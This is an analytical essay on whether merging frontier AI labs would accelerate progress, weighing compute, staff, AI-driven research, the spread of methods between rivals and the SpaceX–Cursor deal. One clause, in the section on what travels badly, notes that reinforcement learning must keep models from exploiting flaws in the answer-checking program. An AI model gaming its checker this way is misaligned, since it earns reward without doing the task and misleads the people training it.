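There is no reliable estimate of λ for AI labs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include it in their model as a "parallelization penalty" but leave measuring it to later work. Researchers have instead estimated r, the ratio of λ to β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. An r of 1.5 could mean a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.33, in which case merging four labs that shared nothing would double the pace of progress. It could also mean a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.6, in which case the pace would be 3.5 times as fast. As long as staff grow at a steady rate, both pairs predict the same progress. Only an abrupt change in staff could show which pair is right, and Meta's was too small and coincided with too many other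 changes.

The model's L also measures only headcount, while Meta was paying for quality. Hiring sixteen people would hardly change L at a company of Meta's size. Given the pay Meta offered, Zuckerberg must have thought a few researchers were worth hundreds of others. If he was right, pooling whole workforces would add little more than pooling their best researchers.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

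Greenblatt's formula, used above to estimate the value of freed compute, assumes that a lab can partly make up for a shortage of researchers with more chips, and for a shortage of chips with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

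Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory results. When they measured research compute in FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as would be expected if they could replace researchers with compute.

For the other estimate, they counted experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. The labs kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. This estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

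The data are not enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, but assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate "badly wrong". Their first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. A different calculation lowered σ to 0.89, which would make chips and people weak complements.

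The disagreement is mainly about how much a lab can learn from small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 1e25. A researcher who tested it only on small models might discard it. If many important methods are like this, researchers need large experiments and the second estimate is closer to the truth.

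A merger that pools chips and people in the same proportion avoids part of this problem, because each researcher has as much compute as before. Whether compute and researchers can substitute for each other matters when a lab adds one without the other, as Meta would have done if it had hired researchers without adding compute. It also matters if the merged project spends its compute on a bigger model. If four labs merge and train a model with four times the compute, they can run no more near-frontier experiments than one of them could before, because each experiment takes four times as much compute. If the second estimate is right, the extra researchers would then not speed up discovery, and the project would have to choose between training a much larger model and making full use of its staff.

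### When compute buys research labour

So far L has meant people, but AI systems now do part of the research, and a lab gets more of their labour by running more copies. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers a lab can run equals its inference compute times the efficiency of its algorithms, divided by the compute each worker needs. A merger that pools chips therefore also pools AI researchers, even if no staff move between labs.

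METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published the most detailed evidence on how far this has gone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. It reports that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. These models also usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

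METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate of the speedup is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

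Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must have grown if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Growth in compute accounts for part of that progress and did not speed up, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Discovering methods depends about equally on labour and experiment compute, so labour must have grown by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at a factor of about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

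Merging four equal labs would give the project four times the research labour of one. If Cotra is right, Anthropic got more than twice that from its own models. She doubts it could have achieved as much by hiring, however many people it added, because ten people do not do ten times the work of one. An AI system that makes each researcher ten times as fast avoids most of the duplication and meetings that lower λ.

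Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain OpenAI made a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. If the gain is the same, AI labour explains less of Anthropic's speed-up, and Cotra's figure of ten is too high.

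The table below shows how AI labour would change what each part of a merger contributes. The calculation is for four equal labs that shared nothing before merging. It uses Greenblatt's exponents, with a λ of 0.5 applied to labour and compute together. AI workers are added to human ones, and pooling chips pools both experiment compute and AI labour.

| Who does the research | Pool only people | Pool only chips | Pool both |
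|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.46 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| AI does nine-tenths | 1.07 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| AI does everything | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When humans do the research, pooling people is worth slightly more than pooling chips. Once AI does nine-tenths of the work, nearly all of the gain comes from pooling chips, and the merged project could leave the other labs' staff where they are. The total gain from merging stays the same, however, and might even fall, since copies of one model may have the same ideas more often than people from four labs do.

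AI labour could also make a lead worth more if better models speed up research enough to produce still better models without more staff or compute. The leading project would then pull further ahead, and the two-year limit above would not hold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure is around 9% and rising, but stress that both numbers are uncertain.

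The table's weak point is its assumption that an AI worker can replace a human one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, although METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Work inside the labs is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal data with METR-style extrapolations. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's models managed on real work.

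As long as people have to choose the research direction, AI labour multiplies their work instead of replacing it. Researchers with unusually good judgement become more valuable, since ten or a hundred times as much work now depends on each of their choices, while the rest of a lab's staff are easier to do without. This is a stronger reason to hire a few people, as Meta did, than to merge whole workforces.

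### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The other new evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which the company's chief scientist published in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

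OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

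This does not mean that AI progress overall became seven times faster. Capability indices show no matching break in trend. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) reports that open models with the same loss still improved, at about half the rate of the best open models overall.

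The record also doesn't show that AI researchers caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. The timing fits this explanation, because the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. OpenAI did not publish the FLOP behind each model, so outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, or use the curve to predict how much progress a merged project's chips would produce.

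If gw is right, this history is evidence against the idea that pooled compute is enough. OpenAI had more chips than any other lab at the end of 2025 and still made little progress in pretraining for two years. Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December 2026, kept falling over the same period, though the two labs used different data and their curves are not directly comparable. Anthropic's researchers may well have known how to avoid whatever was holding OpenAI back, while OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in reinforcement learning. A merged project would have had both kinds of expertise from the start. But each lab needed only a few people with the other's expertise, and it could have hired them without a merger.

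## Know-how that already spreads between rivals: the copying of reasoning models

Labs also learn from each other without hiring each other's staff. The clearest example began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. By the end of February 2025, five other companies had released reasoning models.

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This training makes reasoning that leads to right answers more likely, so the model gets better at catching mistakes and trying other approaches. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time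 per question.

OpenAI published those two trends but not the algorithm, the training data or the amount of compute. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for doing so.

### Who followed, and how fast

| Model | Release | Days after o1-preview | Made public | Kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 | Reasoning | Weights, training method |
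| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 | Weights, reasoning | Training method |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 | Reasoning | Weights, training method |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Weights, reasoning, training method | Training data and code |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 158 | Part of the reasoning | Weights, training method |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 | Reasoning | Weights, training method |

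DeepSeek (2024) reported that its first attempt matched o1-preview on AIME and another mathematics test. Maginative noted at the time that DeepSeek gave no detailed benchmarks or account of the training. Two months later, the company described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, a simple program checked them, and training reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, for example, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets a strong push up and each wrong one a weaker push down. This taught the model to reason without any human-written reasoning to imitate, but it wrote badly and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, also sets out:

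1. Train the model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to problems with answers that a program can check.
3. Have the model produce many answers, keep the best, mix in other kinds of writing, and train on the resulting 800,000 or so examples.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding answers that people would prefer.

The dates in the table don't measure copying alone, because some rivals were already close. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, Anthropic already had its models write thinking that users could not see, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

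The dates also don't show how long OpenAI had been working on the method. Press reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q*, whose model could solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was an early version of o1, as many observers assumed, Google was about 13 months behind OpenAI's research, though only three months behind its product. The longer delay matters more for judging a merger, because a merged project would share a method when somebody found it.

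### How methods get from one lab to another

The most useful thing rivals learned from o1 was probably that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. Suppose a lab has ten candidate methods, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 months on average, but a lab that knows which one works needs only one month. OpenAI kept its algorithm secret, but it still spared rivals much of the search by saying which general method it had used. Any lab that sells a model reveals some information of this kind.

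Papers give more detail. Once DeepSeek published R1's recipe, every American lab could use it for free. The paper also described two approaches that failed, which labs rarely do. DeepSeek also allowed anyone to train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The leading American labs publish much less about how they train their best models.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Trade secret law forbids them from taking code or documents, but they still remember which ideas worked. California, where most of the American labs are based, has refused to enforce non-compete agreements since 1872, so the OpenAI staff who joined Meta in 2025 could move at once. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year, by the end of which much of what they know is out of date.

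Suppliers spread know-how too. Several labs buy human-feedback data and training tasks from the same companies. A supplier that has learned from one lab which kinds of data work can offer similar data to another, even if it isn't allowed to resell the original. The labs take this risk seriously, and OpenAI and Google reportedly wound down their work with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it. Nvidia also publishes software for training models on large clusters and helps its customers use their chips efficiently, so labs don't each have to solve those problems from scratch.

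A rival can also learn from a model by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

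MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Even 150,000 could be useful, since it is almost a fifth of the number of examples in R1's third stage. But distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing how its makers produced them or how to improve on them. It is also weak evidence about the effects of a merger, because these labs would not be part of an American project and there is little public evidence of American labs distilling each other's models on this scale.

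### What travels badly

The main idea behind a method spreads faster than the many small choices that make it work well. A lab doing reinforcement learning has to decide how hard to make the problems, how much to adjust the model at each step, and how to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the program that checks its answers. Even DeepSeek did not release R1's training data and code, and the AI company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

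The results of failed experiments spread even less. If nine in ten ideas fail and a lab reveals only the one that succeeds, its rivals may still test the other nine. This repetition could be the biggest drawback of keeping labs separate, since about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to things other than final training runs.

Infrastructure is also hard to copy. Each lab has software that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together, restarts jobs when chips fail and tracks the results. This software is suited to that lab's chips and habits, and an engineer who leaves cannot take it. OpenAI made slow progress in pretraining while Anthropic kept improving, which may be another example of know-how that stayed in one lab for a long time.

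### How far apart the labs are in 2026

Most published measurements of the gap compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The table gives the average delay before open-weight models match a closed model.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
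| Artificial Analysis index, one model, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The two index averages come from Epoch AI's earlier estimate and its 2026 update. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The cyber figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open model GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Both scored 51 on the index, but the best closed model had reached 60 by then.

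The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models?*, which also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The longer delay on private benchmarks suggests that followers catch up fastest on what they can see and measure. They may be copying visible skills or tuning their models for the public tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly reports that the open models are strong on many benchmarks but, in use, handle long documents less reliably and have to be restarted more often.

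The closed labs seem closer to each other than this. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on the Epoch index during 2026. But a small gap doesn't prove that know-how spreads, because two labs with equal staff and chips would stay about level even if neither learned from the other. The Chinese labs are better evidence, because they have far fewer chips than the American leaders. They probably couldn't stay within several months of the frontier without learning a great deal from the labs ahead of them.

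### The same proofs from two labs

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic twice solved the same famous problem at almost the same time.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list is met. Both companies' models found algorithms that beat this limit, with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists OpenAI's release first and Anthropic's shortly after. But Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery by Anthropic's model to October 16, nine days before the date on OpenAI's paper, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent.

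The other was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in an *n* × *n* table of numbers. The determinant has the same formula, except that some terms have minus signs, and computers can calculate it quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Leslie Valiant asked in the 1970s whether there is a similarly fast method for the permanent. Both companies proved that there is not. OpenAI released its paper 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

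The details of the proofs are evidence against copying, despite the speed. Anthropic proved that calculating the permanent takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, while OpenAI's later paper has a weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. A lab that had copied the first proof would presumably have kept the stronger bound. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, though he said he understood little of them yet. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

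Two labs with similar models, the same published literature and the same list of famous problems should sometimes solve the same problem at about the same time. If each lab solves half the problems it tries, and their successes are independent, both will solve a third of the problems that at least one of them solves. Release dates also make the labs look more synchronised than they are. Anthropic had its 3-SAT algorithm for over a week before publishing it, and a lab with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it once a rival has released its own. A hint could still have passed between the labs, such as a rumour that a problem had turned out to be solvable.

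Sometimes the common source is public. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a central question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Scientific American reports that the model used an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been building on the same approach. They released a result on a related problem the night before OpenAI's announcement, and a dispute over credit followed.

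The pairs do show duplicated effort, though its cost varied widely. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) to find its 3-SAT algorithm. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, excluding failed attempts and the cost of making the model. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web. A second attempt at a problem isn't always wasted. The two attempts at VP ≠ VNP produced different bounds.

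Other results from the same weeks each came from a single company. Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI established that the exponent for the fastest possible matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which prompted Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). So the labs differ enough for each to find things the other has not. But results spread quickly once published. Within days of the 3-SAT papers, two computer scientists had written simpler versions of the proof.

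### How much diffusion reduces the gain from merging

The earlier formula for merging four labs extends to any number. If each lab already benefits from a fraction *s* of every rival's work, merging *k* equal labs multiplies the pace of progress by:

(k ÷ (1 + s(k − 1)))^λ

With λ, the exponent on research labour, at 0.5, the results are:

| Labs merged | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
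|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Adding more labs to a merger makes little difference once know-how spreads. At *s* = 0.5, merging any number of labs would raise the pace by at most 41%, because each lab would already benefit from about half the total.

The history of reasoning models suggests that *s* is high for main ideas and low for details and failures. As an illustration, if main ideas made up half the value of research, and rivals got 90% of the benefit of those ideas but only 20% of the benefit of everything else, *s* would be 0.55. Merging four labs would then raise the pace of progress by 23%.

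Delay lowers *s* even if everything spreads in the end. When research effort is growing, the work that reaches a lab today dates from a time when its rivals were doing less. If effort grows by a factor *g* each year and know-how takes *d* years to arrive, then *s* = g^(−d). For four labs with λ at 0.5:

| Delay | Effort doubles each year | Effort grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | s = 0.79, pace × 1.09 | s = 0.46, pace × 1.29 |
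| 12 months | s = 0.50, pace × 1.26 | s = 0.10, pace × 1.75 |

A four-month delay hardly matters while research effort doubles each year, but it sets separate labs back much more if AI systems make that effort grow tenfold. This is a reason to merge late, when AI does most of the research, though AI systems may also shorten the delay by helping labs reproduce each other's methods. The true *s* is probably somewhat lower than in this table, because a lab gains nothing from a rival's discovery if it has made the same one while waiting. But the leading lab has less to learn from its rivals than the formula assumes, so it would gain less from a merger than an average lab.

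Supporters of a merger can reply that secrecy is growing. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, Anthropic is trying to block distillation, and the models that solved 3-SAT were internal ones that outsiders could not query or imitate. If secrecy cut *s* from 0.75 to 0.25, the gain from merging four labs would rise from 11% to 51%. So far, the evidence for such a large fall is weak. Open-weight models have fallen only about a month further behind on Epoch AI's index since 2025, and researchers in California can still change employers freely. But the index doesn't cover methods that labs have yet to use in a released model, which a merged project would share first.

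## Pooling data: SpaceX and Cursor in 2026

Methods spread between labs, but records of how people use a product stay with the company that runs it. Pooling data could therefore speed up progress even where pooling methods would add little. The closest test so far began in April 2026, when SpaceX began working with Cursor, a coding company. SpaceX had the compute because it had absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI two months earlier, and Cursor had the interaction data.

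Cursor makes an editor in which programmers work alongside AI agents. When an agent proposes a change to a program, the programmer accepts, corrects or rejects it, and a model can learn from each choice what good work looks like. More than half of the Fortune 500 used the editor, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). Cursor had also begun to train its own models and wanted to go much further, but it was "bottlenecked by compute", as it said when announcing the partnership.

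The deal let Cursor use SpaceX's Colossus clusters. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration alone, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). In June, days after its stock market debut, SpaceX chose to buy. It wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. The purchase closed on August 14.

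### The joint models

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8, eleven weeks after the partnership began and five weeks before the purchase closed. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, its training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" recording developers and agents at work, along with research papers and science and engineering tasks. Musk called it "Opus-class", after a family of Anthropic models, though Axios' *Scoop* notes that the company did not claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models.

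The independent firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index:

| Model | Release | Index score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 38 | Last model before the joint ones |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | 54 | Cursor data, three times as many parameters |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 61 | Longer training, model-generated data, improved recipe |

*SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Grok 4.5 behind two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI. On a separate test of coding agents, Grok 4.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while using less than a third as many tokens. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one or two points behind Anthropic's two best models. The table shows a seven-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but about two of those points come from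 a rescoring of Grok 4.5, so the real improvement was about five. Grok 4.3 originally scored 53, but on an older version of Artificial Analysis' index.

Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive in three to four weeks, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), but it took nearly six. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares the model with rivals on seven benchmarks. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three. Its losses to Fable 5.1 include CursorBench, Cursor's own coding test, by 46.3% to 51.8%. Any decisive advantage from Cursor's data should have shown up on that test.

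### How much of the gain came from the data

SpaceX changed several other things at the same time as it pooled data, so the rise of 16 points in ten weeks is weaker evidence for pooling than it looks.

The model was three times larger than its predecessor, at 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Size probably explains a good part of the improvement. On a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 got 52% of questions right, up from 35%, but it also became much more likely to guess wrongly when it did not know the answer. Artificial Analysis considers this combination common in larger models, and records of people editing code are unlikely to have taught the model so many facts.

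SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), it also credited its data filtering, which included removing duplicates and scoring for quality. New staff are another possible cause. Two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had moved to xAI in February, The American Bazaar reported, and the partnership put the rest of Cursor's team to work on the same model.

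Other labs improved about as quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six labs, including SpaceX, had a model above 50 on the index by mid-July, up from two in early June. Meta is the most useful comparison because its Muse Spark scored just below Grok 4.3 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). In July, Meta's next model scored 51 and Grok 4.5 scored 54. If Muse Spark, like Grok 4.3, would have scored about 38 on the new version of the index, Meta gained 13 points without Cursor, while SpaceX gained 16. That would leave only three points for everything SpaceX did differently, including its larger model. At SpaceX's pace over the following five weeks, three points is about three weeks of progress. This is a rough estimate, since the new index may have treated Muse Spark differently and Meta had advantages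 of its own.

Grok 4.5's strengths are some evidence that Cursor's data helped. The model did best on coding and other work that takes an agent many steps, and it used fewer tokens than its rivals. It could have learned this from records of programmers stopping an agent when it went wrong, although reinforcement learning could have had the same effect. Cursor's own benchmark is weaker evidence, because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an old copy of the company's code and Cursor could not tell how much that helped.

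Cursor offered models from several labs, so its records of programmers at work probably contain output from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as well as the programmers' own judgement. If those records went into the training data, part of the benefit came from distilling rivals' models. To settle the matter, SpaceX would have to train the same model twice, once with Cursor's data and once without.

### What the merger cost

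At the price Berg and Ho used for H100s, $60 billion would buy about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as xAI had at the end of 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for buying chips, since the money also bought a business with paying customers and SpaceX already had compute to rent out. But SpaceX did not need to own Cursor to train Grok 4.5 with it. The $10 billion collaboration would have been enough, just as Anthropic could use Colossus 1 without buying xAI.

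The purchase also disrupted Cursor's supply of models. Two weeks after it closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor on November 12 and withhold new models until then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. A clause in the contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership.

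OpenAI later extended the deadline, and on December 2 it reversed the decision. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the new agreement will also bring OpenAI's Astra models to more developers and businesses. Grok Build is SpaceX's new name for Cursor. The agreement puts stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor therefore lost access to new OpenAI models for about three months, although in August the loss had seemed likely to be permanent.

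Even a temporary dispute of this kind could reduce the data SpaceX receives. Cursor offered every leading lab's models, which gave programmers a reason to choose it, and if they left, SpaceX would stop receiving the records it had paid for. If all the American labs merged, no American rival would be left to withdraw its models, but customers could still move to foreign or open-weight ones.

On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that even after the partnership his AI unit was still trailing its rivals, and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Grok 4.6 had drawn level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the index only two days earlier. Musk may have been thinking of rivals' unreleased models, or he may just have wanted to motivate his new employees.

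### Which data belong to one lab

What a larger merger would gain depends on how much of each lab's data the other labs lack.

| Type of data | Example | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Web pages, public code | Every lab has largely the same |
| Licensed text | News archives, forum posts | Often several labs |
| Interaction data | Edits that a programmer accepts or rejects | One lab |
| Human-feedback data | A rater's choice between two answers | One lab, though others may buy similar data |
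| Training environments | A broken program, with tests that check the repair | Some belong to one lab, others to every lab that buys them |

A publisher can license the same archive to more than one lab, so licensed text is not necessarily exclusive. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. Training environments are simulated workplaces in which an agent attempts a task and a program scores the result.

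Interaction data is the most clearly private kind, but one lab's records may still resemble another's. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both learned from programmers who use their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. SpaceX acquired a kind of data it had little of, whereas a merger of the leading labs would mostly give each more of a kind it already had. SpaceX's gain from Cursor's data, whatever its size, is therefore probably larger than a leading lab could expect from a rival's.

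### What more data is worth

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's pretraining loss. The standard form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data and an unlimited number of parameters, since nobody can predict text perfectly. B/D^β is the part of the loss that comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as D grows.

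Suppose four labs have equally large data sets, and half of each set is common to all four. Merging them adds up one copy of the common half and four different private halves, so D grows to 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times its old size. With β at 0.3, the data term is multiplied by 2.5^(−0.3) = 0.76, a fall of 24%. The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Share of data common to all four labs | Size of the pool | Fall in the data term |
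|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 times one lab's | 34% |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 24% |
| 90% | 1.3 times | 8% |

Public text is close to the bottom row and interaction data to the top one.

The published exponents are now mostly of historical interest. DeepMind researchers estimated β at 0.28 in 2022, using models far smaller than today's, and Epoch AI got about 0.37 when it refitted their results in 2024. The fall in the example would be 23% with the first value and 29% with the second. Labs have since changed their methods and cleaned their data, so the current exponent could be different.

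Even a 24% fall in the data term would lower the total loss only slightly, because the data term is a small part of it. With DeepMind's constants, the data term is 0.084 for a lab with 15 trillion tokens, and pooling would lower the total loss by 0.019, or about 1%. OpenAI's loss on its own code has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, so the gain equals roughly six weeks of progress at that rate, or ten months at the slower rate before February. This comparison is rough because the losses are measured on different texts, but pooling would clearly give only a one-time gain.

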